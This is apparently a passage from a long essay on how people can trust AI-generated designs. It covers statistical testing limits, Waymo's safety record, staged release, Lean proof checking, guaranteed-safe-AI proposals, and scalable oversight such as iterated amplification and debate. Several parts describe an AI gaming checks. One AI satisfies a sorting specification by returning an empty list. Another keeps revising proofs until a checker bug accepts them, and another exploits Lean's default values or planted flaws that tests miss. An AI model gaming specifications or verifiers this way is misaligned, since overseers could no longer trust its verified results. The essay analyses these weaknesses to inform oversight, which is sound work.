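Engineers make a version of this case that doesn't require the AI to be especially reliable. Christian Agrell directs AI research at DNV, a Norwegian risk-management company that certifies ships and industrial equipment. In Digi.no's *Vi må bygge systemer som tåler at KI feiler* ("We must build systems that can tolerate AI failing", 2026), Agrell argues that people can judge whether a use of AI is justifiable without understanding every calculation the AI performs.

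Agrell thinks "Is this AI safe?" has no clear answer, and would rather ask what can go wrong when people use it for a particular task. An autonomous ship, for instance, might misread its surroundings and choose a course that risks a collision. The rest of the ship then has to catch the error, which it could do with an independent monitor, fixed limits that the AI cannot exceed, a person who can overrule critical decisions, or a mechanism that intervenes automatically. If an important function fails, the ship goes into a safe state. Safety engineers have long treated human error and broken parts this way, expecting failures and building barriers so that one failure does not become an accident.

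Agrell argues that waiting for perfect technology is also risky, because Norwegian industry could fall behind competitors that use AI. Rather than move as fast as possible, Agrell would use risk management to decide where to move fast and where to hold back. DNV (2026) adds that an AI system does not behave like a fixed component, so a single approval is not enough and assurance has to continue throughout the system's life.

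This seems to be the most practical form of the view, but people can be ignorant of the AI's inner workings only if they know a good deal about ships, including how long one takes to stop and which courses are dangerous. They also need to know that the monitor won't fail for the same reason as the AI. And there has to be a safe state to fall back on. A ship in open water can often stop, but an aeroplane has to keep flying until it reaches a runway.

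### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a design has the same unknown probability *p* of failing in every trial, and the trials are independent of one another. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

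n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

p ≈ 3/n

By what statisticians call the *rule of three*, 300 trials without a failure put the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate at about 1 percent. If the true rate were higher, at least 95 percent of such test series would have included a failure. A doctor who had given chloroform to fifty patients without a death could rule out only death rates above about 6 percent. Ruling out a rate above one in 3,000 would have taken about 9,000 patients without a death.

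The same formula works for hours of operation if the failure rate stays constant. Some safety-critical equipment in civil aircraft must fail less than once in a billion hours. Setting 3/*n* equal to one in a billion gives a test length of three billion hours without a failure. One unit would take about 340,000 years, and ten thousand units running side by side would take 34 years. A single failure during the test would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours.

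In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli did a similar calculation for a requirement ten times as strict, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a whole ten-hour flight. They calculated that testers would wait an average of about 1.14 million years for the first failure with one copy of the system, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

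They also considered two shortcuts. The first was to fix each bug as testers find it and extrapolate from the improvement. In one program from an earlier experiment, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to less than 0.001 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would be good enough after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those bugs would again take about 340,000 years.

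The second shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two of them will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Testing also can't establish independence at the level required, because versions that fail together once in ten million hours would most likely get through a century of testing without a joint failure.

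Butler and Finelli found an exception. If a system receives only one input a day, and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, the testing takes about 16 months instead of a million years. This doesn't help with flight controls, which process ten or more inputs a second. Engineers could either accept a weaker requirement or stop trying to confirm the strict one by experiment, and Butler and Finelli found neither option appealing.

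The software-reliability researchers Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached much the same conclusion in a 1993 paper. They found that even tests combined with other evidence, such as redundancy and good engineering practice, fell short of some real requirements, often by several orders of magnitude. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, judged that this still held. Faster computers had made far more simulated testing possible, but the simulation might not be faithful and the program that marks the answers might not be correct. Littlewood and Strigini also corrected readers who thought they had set a fixed numerical limit, since the limit depends on the system and on the evidence people can collect about it.

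Engineers still argue over what the 1993 paper showed. In *FOSDEM talk by Paul Sherwood*, a thread on an engineers' mailing list, Jones (2025) objected to a colleague's reading that the paper rules out statistical evaluation before use. Jones thinks it shows only that such testing takes a lot of work and may cost too much. The difference may not matter much to anyone who would need 340,000 years of testing.

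Most designs don't need to be nearly this reliable. A hospital with a spare refrigerator can accept a one-in-a-thousand chance each year that the main one will break down. For designs like that, testing is practical and the case for relying on it is strong.

For the rest, people need some reason besides the tests to expect few failures. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) uses Bayesian statistics, which combine test results with what people had reason to believe beforehand. Extreme reliability requirements call for a very strong prior belief, and in 2019 justifying one that strong was still an unsolved problem. Understanding a design might help justify such a belief, but the refrigerant's chemists would struggle to do this because their accepted models predicted that the blend would be mediocre.

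### Two designs that nobody planned

In the mid-1990s Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, used a computer program to evolve a circuit that tells a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz one. The program started with fifty random ways of wiring a hundred cells on a reconfigurable chip. It loaded each one onto the actual chip, scored how well the output separated the tones, and bred the next fifty from the better ones. After a few thousand rounds it had a circuit that did the job almost perfectly, without the clock that human designers normally use to time signals.

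Thompson found that fewer than half of the cells mattered. A few of those had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit worked worse when Thompson held them at a fixed value. These cells presumably affected their neighbours through the power supply or stray electromagnetic effects. The same wiring performed less well when Thompson loaded it onto another part of the chip. The circuit worked properly only across a range of about ten degrees Celsius, roughly the range the laboratory had gone through during the experiment.

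So the circuit passed its tests partly because of the physical quirks of one chip at room temperature. Thompson later scored candidates on several chips at different temperatures and got more robust circuits, but he could make this fix only once he knew that temperature and the choice of chip mattered.

NASA launched three small satellites in 2006 for its Space Technology 5 (ST5) mission. A team at NASA's Ames Research Center used an evolutionary program to design an antenna for them. The result looks like a bent paperclip, and it is hard to say why each kink is where it is. When NASA changed the planned orbit, the team evolved a new antenna within about a month. Engineers tested the new antenna on the ground, and it worked in space.

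The ST5 engineers could not explain the antenna's shape as they could explain one of their own designs, but they could predict what it would do. They could use standard electromagnetic theory to calculate the signal from a wire bent in any way, and they could reproduce the important conditions of spaceflight on the ground. The mission lasted only about three months, so slow deterioration hardly mattered. The invented refrigerant is more like Thompson's circuit. It works for reasons that the accepted models leave out, so nobody knows which changes in its surroundings would stop it working.

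### Waymo's record

Driverless taxis from Waymo, an Alphabet company, have one of the largest track records of any AI system that could kill someone. Waymo analysed more than 270 million miles driven without a human driver in five metropolitan areas through June 2026. Its cars were involved in 841 fewer crashes that caused injury than human drivers would have been over the same distance, a reduction of 82 percent (about 185 crashes instead of about 1,026). For crashes with serious injuries or deaths, Waymo reports a reduction of 95 percent, or 55 fewer crashes, leaving about three.

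The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety independently studied about 50 million of the earlier miles. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that Waymo's rate was higher than the human rate in only one of the four cities, Austin.

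A gap of more than 800 injury crashes is far too large to be luck. The evidence on deaths is thinner because deaths are rare, at a little over one per 100 million miles on American roads. By the rule of three, even 270 million miles without a death would rule out only rates above 1.1 per 100 million miles, which is close to the human average.

The record also covers only some kinds of driving. In an earlier version of its data page, Waymo described its human benchmarks as rates for surface streets, and analysts caution that the cars drive only on pre-mapped urban roads, according to Quartz (2026). In November 2026 California barred the cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard". *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that several cars had driven into a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic.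 Waymo said there had been no collisions or injuries. It paused freeway rides across the country but continued rides on city streets. It had allowed freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

The 82 percent figure is consistent with this, because a car can be much safer than a person on city streets and still handle a closed freeway badly. The suspension is even mildly encouraging for people who trust tests. Police officers saw the problem as it happened, nobody was hurt, and Waymo could take its whole fleet off the freeways at once. But construction closures are common, and it is a little worrying that the cars encountered them on public roads before being able to handle them.

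### What tests miss

The designs in Thompson's laboratory and on California's freeways faced conditions that their earlier tests had not covered well. Someone could have added those conditions to the tests, but nobody in 1930 would have thought to test chlorofluorocarbons in the stratosphere.

Tests can miss slow harm even when people know what to look for. The rule of three treats all hours as interchangeable, so ten thousand machines running for a month count for as much as one machine running for 833 years. This is often reasonable for software that doesn't change. But if the refrigerant starts to decompose in its sixth year, none of the ten thousand machines will show the problem within the month.

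Chemists can speed up a refrigerant's ageing by sealing it in a glass tube with oil and strips of metal and baking it for weeks. A common rule of thumb is that reactions double in speed with every ten-degree rise in Celsius temperature. At 80 degrees above the normal temperature, they would go 256 (2⁸) times as fast, so about three weeks of baking would equal fifteen years of ageing. This assumes that the same reactions happen in the hot tube as in the machine. Nobody knows what the fourth compound in the invented blend does at either temperature, so the chemists would need some of the missing explanation before they could interpret the test.

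Rare inputs matter because people use a successful product far more times than anyone can test it. Suppose a program fails on one input in a billion. A million random tests have about a 0.1 percent chance of revealing the flaw. If ten million people then each use the program ten thousand times, it will fail about a hundred times. Random testing is even less likely to reveal a flaw that somebody planted to appear only on an input testers would never try, and some planted flaws cannot be found by any efficient test.

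### Staged release, and where it runs out

Since no test before release is long enough, people can release a design slowly and learn from its use. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes how to do this for self-driving cars through confidence bootstrapping. At each stage, operators calculate a cautious lower bound on the chance that the cars will get through the next period without failure. They limit use at first to reduce the risk, and can expand it as safe driving accumulates and the bound rises.

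This works well for a car that fails suddenly and in plain view. For the refrigerant, it depends on how fast the release proceeds compared with how fast the harm appears. Suppose the maker fills 1,000 machines in the first year and, as long as nothing goes wrong, ten times as many each year as the year before. By the end of the fifth year, about 11.1 million machines contain the blend, and all of them work. The first seals fail in the sixth year. More than 99 percent of the machines went into service in the fourth and fifth years, when the evidence seemed strongest.

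A regulator could avoid this by keeping the first 1,000 machines running for fifteen years before letting anyone sell more. The public would go without the efficient refrigerant in the meantime, which might be acceptable when the old refrigerants work. A less restrictive rule would let sales grow but require owners to replace the fluid before it got older than the oldest fluid in the test group. If the test machines had run for seven years without trouble, other owners could keep the same fluid for at most six. The seals would then fail in the test group first, as long as those machines ran at least as hot and as hard as everyone else's.

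Monitoring adds some protection against harms that nobody predicted, but somebody has to choose what to measure. An inspector who checks seals won't notice a rise in asthma. Health records might show the rise if some towns kept the old refrigerant for comparison, but the regulator would have to arrange that before the new blend reached every town.

Being able to switch back also takes advance planning. Someone must keep making the old refrigerant, the machines must be able to run on it, and enough technicians must be available to change the fluid in millions of machines. All of that costs money even in years when nothing goes wrong, so manufacturers will be tempted to stop paying for it.

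Agrell's barriers can shut down a machine, but they can't recover gas that has already leaked. If ten million air conditioners each hold a kilogram of the blend and leak 2 percent a year, 200 tonnes escape annually. The regulator would need to know what the four compounds do in the atmosphere before the first large release, and would have to rely on chemists who can work that out.

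## The case for checking a proof instead of the design

Tests cover only the cases that somebody tries, whereas a mathematical proof can cover every case, including the one input in a billion that no tester would reach. People who favour proofs would accept any design from an AI system, however strange, if it came with a proof that the design meets its specification. They don't ask anyone to understand the design or to follow the proof, which a small program can check.

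### How a program checks a proof

A *formal proof* includes every step, even those that a proof in a mathematics journal would leave for readers to fill in. Its author writes it in an artificial language, and every line must either be an axiom (a starting assumption) or follow from earlier lines by one of a few fixed rules. For example, one rule allows the line "B" when the earlier lines include "A" and "if A, then B". A program can apply this rule by comparing symbols, whatever A and B are about.

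A program that does this is a *proof checker*. In Lean, the system that OpenAI and Anthropic use for their AI-generated proofs, elaborate software helps people and AI systems write a proof, but a small core makes the final check. The core doesn't have to find the proof, which is usually the hard part. Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026), in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, point out that an error by whoever finds a proof can make the check fail but cannot make a false statement pass. So it matters little whether the AI system that found the proof was skilled, lucky or hostile. A saboteur who knows a test protocol might be able to design a flaw that it misses, but reading the code of a sound proof checker doesn't help anyone get a false statement past it.

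People still have to trust that the checker is sound. Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues, who work on a similar system called Coq (now Rocq), wrote in 2020 that its developers had found about one critical bug a year in its core. A mathematician is unlikely to exploit such a bug by accident, but an AI system that keeps revising its proofs until the checker accepts them is more likely to. It therefore makes sense to run important proofs through a second, independently written checker.

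The axioms have to be right too. If they contradict each other, any statement can be proved from them. Lean has three standard axioms, but an author can add others. An author can also write "sorry" in place of a step to be filled in later. Both additions are easy to detect. The tools that Eigner and colleagues built count a Lean result as a proof only if it uses no extra axioms and contains no "sorry".

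That leaves the statement that the proof establishes, and no program can tell whether it is the statement people wanted.

### A sorting program that returns nothing

Suppose a firm wants a program that sorts lists of numbers, and it writes the specification as "the output is in order". An AI system supplies a program that ignores its input and returns an empty list. An empty list has no two items out of order, so the program meets the specification for every input. The proof is very short, and the checker rightly accepts it.

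The firm adds a requirement that the output contain the same numbers as the input. Given 3, 1, 3, a program could still return 1, 3, which contains the same numbers but omits a duplicate. So the firm requires each number to appear exactly as often in the output as in the input. Now the only acceptable output is 1, 3, 3, and no program that meets the specification can return a wrong answer.

A program that meets the specification can still be bad. One that tries every order until it finds the right one would meet it, but 20 different numbers have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders. At a billion orders a second, the program could take 77 years. Another program could sort the list correctly and also send a copy to a stranger. To exclude such programs, the firm has to think of adding a time limit and a ban on side effects to the specification.

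Trying to prove that a design meets even a modest specification can reveal faults that years of use have missed. Programmers all over the world had relied on the sorting routine in Java's standard library for years when Stijn de Gouw and colleagues tried in 2015 to prove that it never crashes. They could not complete the proof, and they discovered that a specially arranged list of about 67 million items crashes the routine.

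### Claim, artefact and verdict

Eigner and colleagues describe every automated check in terms of three objects. The *claim* is what an author states, in words or formulas. The *artefact* is what the tool runs, such as a formal theorem, a statistical script or a simulation. The *verdict* is what the tool reports. In the sorting example, the firm's claim was that the program sorts, the artefact was a formal statement that the output is in order, and the verdict was "proof accepted". A good proof checker gives a reliable verdict on the artefact, but somebody still has to establish that the artefact matches the claim.

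Most of their cases of a mismatch come from *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026), which studies what happens when AI systems translate ordinary mathematics into Lean. In one example, a user wants to show that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, but wrongly factorizes the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². Asked to put this argument into Lean, a chatbot produced a valid proof using the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). The theorem is true, but a user who saw only that Lean had accepted the translation would think the original argument was sound.

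Another example comes from Lean's default values. Every natural number *n* is the sum of two natural numbers, since *n* equals *n* + 0, so there is no smallest natural number that isn't. But Lean defines the smallest member of an empty set of natural numbers as 0, so an AI system can prove things about this number as if it existed. Lean has a similar default for the largest member of an empty set of real numbers, which could matter to engineers. If a specification limits the highest leak rate in a set of test records, and the set is empty, the highest leak rate comes out as 0 and the design passes.

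The mismatches also occur in important work. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that a smooth flow can develop infinite values in a finite time under the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The proof settled one of the best-known problems in mathematics. Scientific American reports that, according to OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck, the company developed it over a weekend. OpenAI published a paper for people to read and a Lean version. Bastounis and colleagues found that one estimate needs four extra derivatives of a function in the paper but five in the Lean version, so Lean had certified a weaker estimate than the paper's. In another part of the proof, the Lean version reaches a different bound by a different argument.

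Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, and they don't say that the paper is wrong. They object that the Lean check doesn't cover the paper's argument. This hardly matters to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but someone who hopes to learn from the paper has to rely on an explanation that nobody has checked.

The errors were worse in a project by Meta, which announced in spring 2026 that its AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean. Meta counted 45,000 verified declarations. Jack McCarthy, one of the Lean experts who reviewed the results, examined a book in which Meta reported that 56 percent of the target statements had been formalized. He couldn't find one formalized statement without a fatal error. Meta had relied mainly on other AI systems to check whether the translations were faithful.

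Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can decide, for every mathematical text, whether the objects it describes are well defined, and therefore whether a faithful translation exists. The result covers all possible texts, including ones constructed to be awkward, so it doesn't show how often a translator will fail on ordinary ones. The Meta project is better evidence of that. The Leiden Declaration, a statement on AI that mathematicians issued in June 2026, warns that translation between the human and computer versions of an argument can make formalized arguments unreliable.

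Eigner and colleagues propose an audit to catch such errors. The author fixes the wording of each claim before any tool runs. Someone then translates each artefact literally back into plain language, and changes one assumption at a time to see whether the check still passes when it shouldn't. This would have exposed the error in the first sorting specification, because the proof would have succeeded whatever the input was.

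Eigner and colleagues tried the checking tools, though not the full audit, on two small claims. One was that the maximum of x·e⁻ˣ for x ≥ 0 is 0.37. The exact maximum is 1/e, or about 0.3679, so the claim is false if 0.37 is meant exactly and true if it is rounded. The tools refuted the first reading and proved the second, but only the claim's author knows which was intended. Eigner and colleagues acknowledge that the same AI wrote the formal versions for all three tools, so it could have misread a claim the same way each time.

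A person can do this comparison fairly easily for a famous theorem. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, which would take about nine working years to read at one line every five seconds, eight hours a day. But the theorem itself fits on one line, and mathematicians know what it means. A specification for an aeroplane is much longer, and any omission can be as serious as the missing items in the sorting example.

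### Proofs that came before understanding

In 1976, Appel and Haken announced a proof of the four-colour theorem. They showed that if any map needed five colours, the simplest such map would contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions. They used about 1,200 hours of computer time to show that none of those arrangements can occur in such a map.

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that accepting the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem would require mathematicians to change what they meant by "proof", because it relied on something like an experiment. Some people also doubted the parts done by hand, which ran to hundreds of pages and contained errors that had to be repaired. But mathematicians working without computers had not done better. Alfred Kempe published a proof of the theorem in 1879, and nobody noticed it was wrong for eleven years.

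In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof of the four colour theorem in Coq, covering both the computer's work and the human reasoning. This settled whether the theorem was true but did little to explain why four colours are enough. The mathematician William Thurston had written in 1994 that the controversy showed people wanted to understand a proof as well as know that the theorem was true, and that it was never really about correctness.

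An AI result from October 2026, on a puzzle known as 3-SAT, went differently. The puzzle has *n* switches and a list of conditions. Each condition names three switches and a position for each, and is met if at least one of the three is in its named position. The task is to find out whether any setting of the switches meets every condition. Trying all the settings takes 2ⁿ steps. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that every method needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps for some fixed *c* greater than zero. Many results about the difficulty of other problems assumed that the hypothesis was true.

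OpenAI's model refuted the hypothesis. It found a method whose number of steps is roughly

2^(n × log log n / √(log n))

up to a constant in the exponent. As *n* grows, log log *n* / √(log *n*) shrinks towards zero, so the exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of *n*. Anthropic published its own refutation shortly afterwards.

The next day, Stefan Szeider of TU Wien published a note, *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*. Szeider did not judge the proof but found that the Lean theorem correctly states the intended result, with a bound slightly weaker than the paper's that still refutes the hypothesis. Szeider also calculated that the method is no better than trying every setting unless the puzzle has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. An engineer who heard that AI had found a faster way to solve 3-SAT, and relied on it to speed up some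 software, would gain nothing, because the theorem, though correct, does not imply a speedup for puzzles of any practical size.

People began to understand the proof almost at once. Two days after the announcement, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had already posted proofs that aimed for simplicity over the best possible bound. Fortnow had not verified OpenAI's proof, but he thought it safe to assume that the hypothesis was false, and he advised readers who wanted to understand why to start with O'Donnell's version. A still simpler refutation had appeared by late November, according to Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

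People can check a proof themselves and still not understand it. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls spending many hours as a graduate student on a difficult manuscript, until every step seemed right. Fortnow's adviser then asked for the intuition behind the proof, and Fortnow had none. Fortnow found it years later, while writing a different proof of the same result with a colleague. A proof checker similarly verifies the steps without supplying the intuition, but people can still develop it afterwards by working out another proof, as Fortnow did.

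A verified proof may even make this easier. Fortnow normally reads a new proof assuming it is wrong, which is sensible but takes time. With a machine-checked proof, readers can look for the idea right away. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen discusses an AI proof of a problem that Yuen had left open in 2016. Yuen presumes the proof is correct, partly because there is said to be a Lean version, and expects to need some time to digest it.

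Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, are less hopeful. In a September 2026 declaration, they called solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of understanding. *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), from the Chinese business outlet 第一财经, gives their reasons. A famous open problem is useful partly because people usually have to invent new ideas to solve it. They then explain and simplify those ideas, sometimes over decades, until students can learn them. The medallists think AI companies announce solutions too quickly for this to happen properly, and that even correct new ideas from AI need mathematicians to develop them. They also worry about students, who learn to do research by working on problems.

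In *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but expects mathematicians to work together to interpret proofs after AI produces them. They already do this with human work such as the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof fills thousands of pages and is too long for any one person to absorb fully.

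The Exponential Time Hypothesis supports Nguyen's argument, but it was a favourable case because the problem was famous and many experts were ready to put aside other work to read the solution. Few results get that much attention. Eigner and colleagues count 719 manuscripts, in 372 families, in the collection that OpenAI released in October 2026. If two experts needed a month to understand each family, understanding them all would take 62 person-years. About 42 percent of the main results had Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that some of the others could have problems.

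Mathematics is also an unusually safe field in which to verify a result first and understand it later. A theorem stays true while people study it, and a formal proof contains a complete argument that they can try to simplify, even if nobody has yet found a good way to express it. The refrigerant's verified measurements contain no argument to simplify. Both are verified findings in Heidari and Mohseni's terms, but the proof is much more likely to become an understood one.

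### Proofs about machines

Engineers already use formal proofs. A compiler translates programmers' code into instructions for a processor. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues reported finding more than 325 bugs in C compilers by testing them with millions of random programs. One of the compilers was CompCert, whose developers had proved that most of its translation steps preserve a program's meaning. After six years of processor time, Yang and colleagues had found errors in the parts of CompCert without proofs but none in the proved parts.

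Pedro Fonseca and colleagues reported a similar pattern in 2017. They examined three formally verified systems that spread work over many computers, and found 16 bugs. These were in the specifications, the verification tools and the assumptions behind the proofs, such as how the operating system would behave. They found no bugs in the verified protocols.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues want to extend this approach from software to what AI systems do in the world. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), they propose that people should rely on a powerful AI system only with a quantitative guarantee that it is safe. The guarantee has three parts:

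- **A world model** is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- **A safety specification** is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
- **A verifier** produces a proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, and people or programs can check that proof.

In a simple example, the safety specification for a vaccine refrigerator requires the temperature to stay between 2 and 8 °C. In the world model, the cabinet warms by at most 0.1 degrees a minute with the compressor off and cools by at most 0.3 degrees a minute with it on. An AI system proposes a controller that reads the temperature every minute, turns the compressor on at 6 degrees or above, turns it off at 4 or below, and otherwise leaves it as it is.

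If the compressor is off after a reading, the temperature was below 6, so it is below 6.1 at the next reading. If the compressor is on, the temperature was above 4, so it is above 3.7 at the next reading. So a cabinet that starts between 4 and 6 degrees stays between 3.7 and 6.1 forever. No finite test could establish that. The argument would also work for a controller that nobody understood, as long as it switched the compressor in the same way.

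Suppose a nurse leaves the door open on a hot day. The cabinet warms by a degree a minute even with the compressor running, and the vaccines spoil. Every line of the proof is still valid, but the world model did not include the door.

Critics think this problem will make the approach fail wherever it is most needed. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof can only be about symbols, and that guarantees about the physical world need models and measurements that people do not have. Engineers can describe a refrigerator's heat flow well enough, but nobody can describe a human body in enough detail to prove that a new molecule will not harm it.

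Proponents agree that a world model can be wrong, but they don't think it has to be complete. It can describe a range of possibilities instead of a single prediction. The controller's proof, for example, can allow for a thermometer that is wrong by up to 1.5 degrees in either direction. The temperature then stays between 2.2 and 7.6 degrees, which is still acceptable. Proponents would also monitor the system in use and switch to a simple backup when its surroundings stop behaving as the model predicts. A refrigerator that is warming with its compressor on could sound an alarm. People who rely on tests also have a world model, since they assume that future conditions will resemble the test conditions. A proof at least requires people to write their assumptions down, so that others can object to them.

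This reply works well for refrigerators, and probably for ships and power grids, because engineers know the main ways these can go wrong and a monitor can respond in time. It is weaker when a harm is new or slow, because monitoring then has the same limits as after a staged release.

The verifier has improved the most since 2024. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme that Dalrymple launched to build such systems. More importantly, AI systems have become very good at writing formal proofs. When a team in Sydney verified seL4, the core of an operating system, in 2009, the proof took about 20 person-years for fewer than 10,000 lines of code. Fortnow's *Complexity and Lean* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, explained why even obvious facts about how long a computation takes can be very hard to formalize in Lean.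 Fortnow suggested that readers might ignore the post, because by the time it went online OpenAI had released a Lean proof of a major result of that kind.

Even when proofs are easy to produce, the world model can be false and the specification incomplete. If anything, easy proofs make it simpler to attach an impressive certificate to a bad specification. People will probably have to spend more of their effort deciding what to prove.

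Zhu and Lu (2026) would start that work before there is a design. In their *verifiability-first* engineering, verifiability is an objective when engineers formulate problems and break them into parts, so that software can check the answers. A firm that wants a refrigerator controller could let the AI system write any program and then look for a proof, or it could ask only for controllers that switch at two fixed temperatures, for which the proof takes a few lines. That restriction excludes some designs that might save more electricity.

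### What could anyone prove about the refrigerant?

The chemists' accepted world model for ordinary refrigerants is wrong about this blend. An AI system could use the model to prove that the blend cools only moderately well, and a proof checker would accept the proof. Laboratory measurements contradict that conclusion, so at least one of the model's assumptions must be false for this blend. A proof from the same assumptions that the blend will last fifteen years would therefore give very little reason to believe that it will.

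Some useful claims about the blend do not depend on a theory of why it cools. Suppose an air conditioner contains one kilogram of the blend and serves a room of 50 cubic metres. Because matter is conserved, the average concentration in the room cannot exceed 20 grams per cubic metre, even if all the blend escapes. If toxicity tests show that people can safely breathe 60 grams per cubic metre, the average stays below the safe limit however fast the blend leaks. This does not prove that the room is safe, because many refrigerants are heavier than air and collect near the floor, where the concentration may be much higher than the average. The limit also applies only to the blend that was tested, and what leaks in the eighth year may no longer be the same mixture.

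A more cautious proof could cover whatever the blend turns into, because chemical reactions do not create or destroy atoms. Suppose fluorine makes up 70 percent of the blend's mass. In the worst case, all 700 grams of it would combine with hydrogen to form about 740 grams of hydrogen fluoride, a corrosive and poisonous gas. The concentration would be nearly 15 grams per cubic metre, roughly 600 times the level that the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health considers immediately dangerous. The blend would therefore fail, but so would R-134a, which is about three-quarters fluorine and has cooled cars and refrigerators for decades. A world model that allows for every way the atoms could combine rules out nearly every refrigerant of this kind, and building a less cautious one would require knowledge of the chemistry that nobody has.

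Under verifiability-first engineering, the manufacturer would change its request to the AI system. It could ask for a machine that keeps the refrigerant in a sealed unit outdoors and sends only chilled water into the building. Engineers could then prove a good deal about the pipes, valves and shut-off controls without knowing what the fourth compound does, and the people indoors would be much safer if the blend decayed. The gas could still escape into the atmosphere, though. The manufacturer could also restrict the search to compounds whose decay chemists can already predict. A proof about ageing would then be useful, but the restriction would have kept the AI system from proposing this blend.

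## The case for letting other AI systems do the checking

If people use only the designs they can already check, they will miss some of the best ones. Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, described the dilemma in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. Suppose an AI system proposes a design for a particle accelerator and justifies it with an "inscrutable argument about physics". People can approve the design and see what happens, or refuse because they don't understand it. If they always refuse such designs, they permanently give up a large part of what AI could do for them.

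Christiano also doubted that people would keep refusing designs they don't understand. Anyone who goes slowly falls behind those who don't, and most people want nicer things next year even without competition.

One solution is to have AI systems help check the designs too. Someone who could not judge the accelerator alone might be able to with a hundred capable assistants. Researchers use the term *scalable oversight* for methods that let people supervise AI work they could not judge unaided. They hope these methods will let people's ability to check designs grow about as fast as AI's ability to produce them.

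### Breaking a question into pieces

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed a training method called iterated amplification. It has four steps:

1. A person takes a question that is too hard to answer alone and breaks it into subquestions.
2. Copies of an AI system answer the subquestions.
3. The person combines their answers into an answer to the original question.
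4. Engineers train the AI system to give that combined answer directly, and the person moves on to harder questions with the improved system.

At first the AI system answers at random, so the person does all the work. The system then learns to answer the easy questions, the person uses it to answer slightly harder ones, and the process repeats. At every stage, the person working with copies of the system only has to do a little better than one copy would alone.

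Christiano and colleagues, for example, compare two designs for a city's transit system. Waiting to see which works better would take about ten years, but a person can ask which design is more useful, which costs more and what might go wrong with each. The question about cost splits into construction, maintenance and disruption, and the one about construction splits into finding similar projects and working out how this one differs. The person never has to grasp a whole design at once, but must still make value judgments, such as how to weigh costs now against costs later.

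If each question is split into five, four times over, the result is 625 small questions, and nobody has to combine more than five answers at a time. But if the conclusion depends on all 625 answers, and the AI system has a 1 percent chance of getting each one wrong, the chance that every answer is right is 0.99⁶²⁵, or about 0.2 percent, so someone needs to know which answers to doubt.

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network, with a hand-written program in place of the person. The AI system learned almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. They acknowledged that the tests did not show whether people can break interesting real problems into smaller parts.

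Splitting a question helps most when the question is hard because it is big. A chemist can split "Will the refrigerant last fifteen years?" into questions about the oil, the seals, the copper and each of the four compounds. One of those questions will be how the fourth compound behaves near warm copper, and splitting it further won't supply the theory that chemists would need to answer it. John Wentworth, who disagrees with Christiano about how hard checking is, argues in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* that a single property like this is enough to block outsourcing if safety depends on it.

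Christiano told 80,000 Hours that the human's role becomes "kind of minimal" by the end of training, when several copies of the AI system oversee the next version. The method then works only if each version keeps the aims that people gave the first one.

### Two AI systems and a judge

The checking would be much easier if an opponent had a reason to look for the wrong answer among the 625. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a game in which two AI systems take turns making short statements about a question, and a person then decides which gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so each system is rewarded for exposing the other's mistakes.

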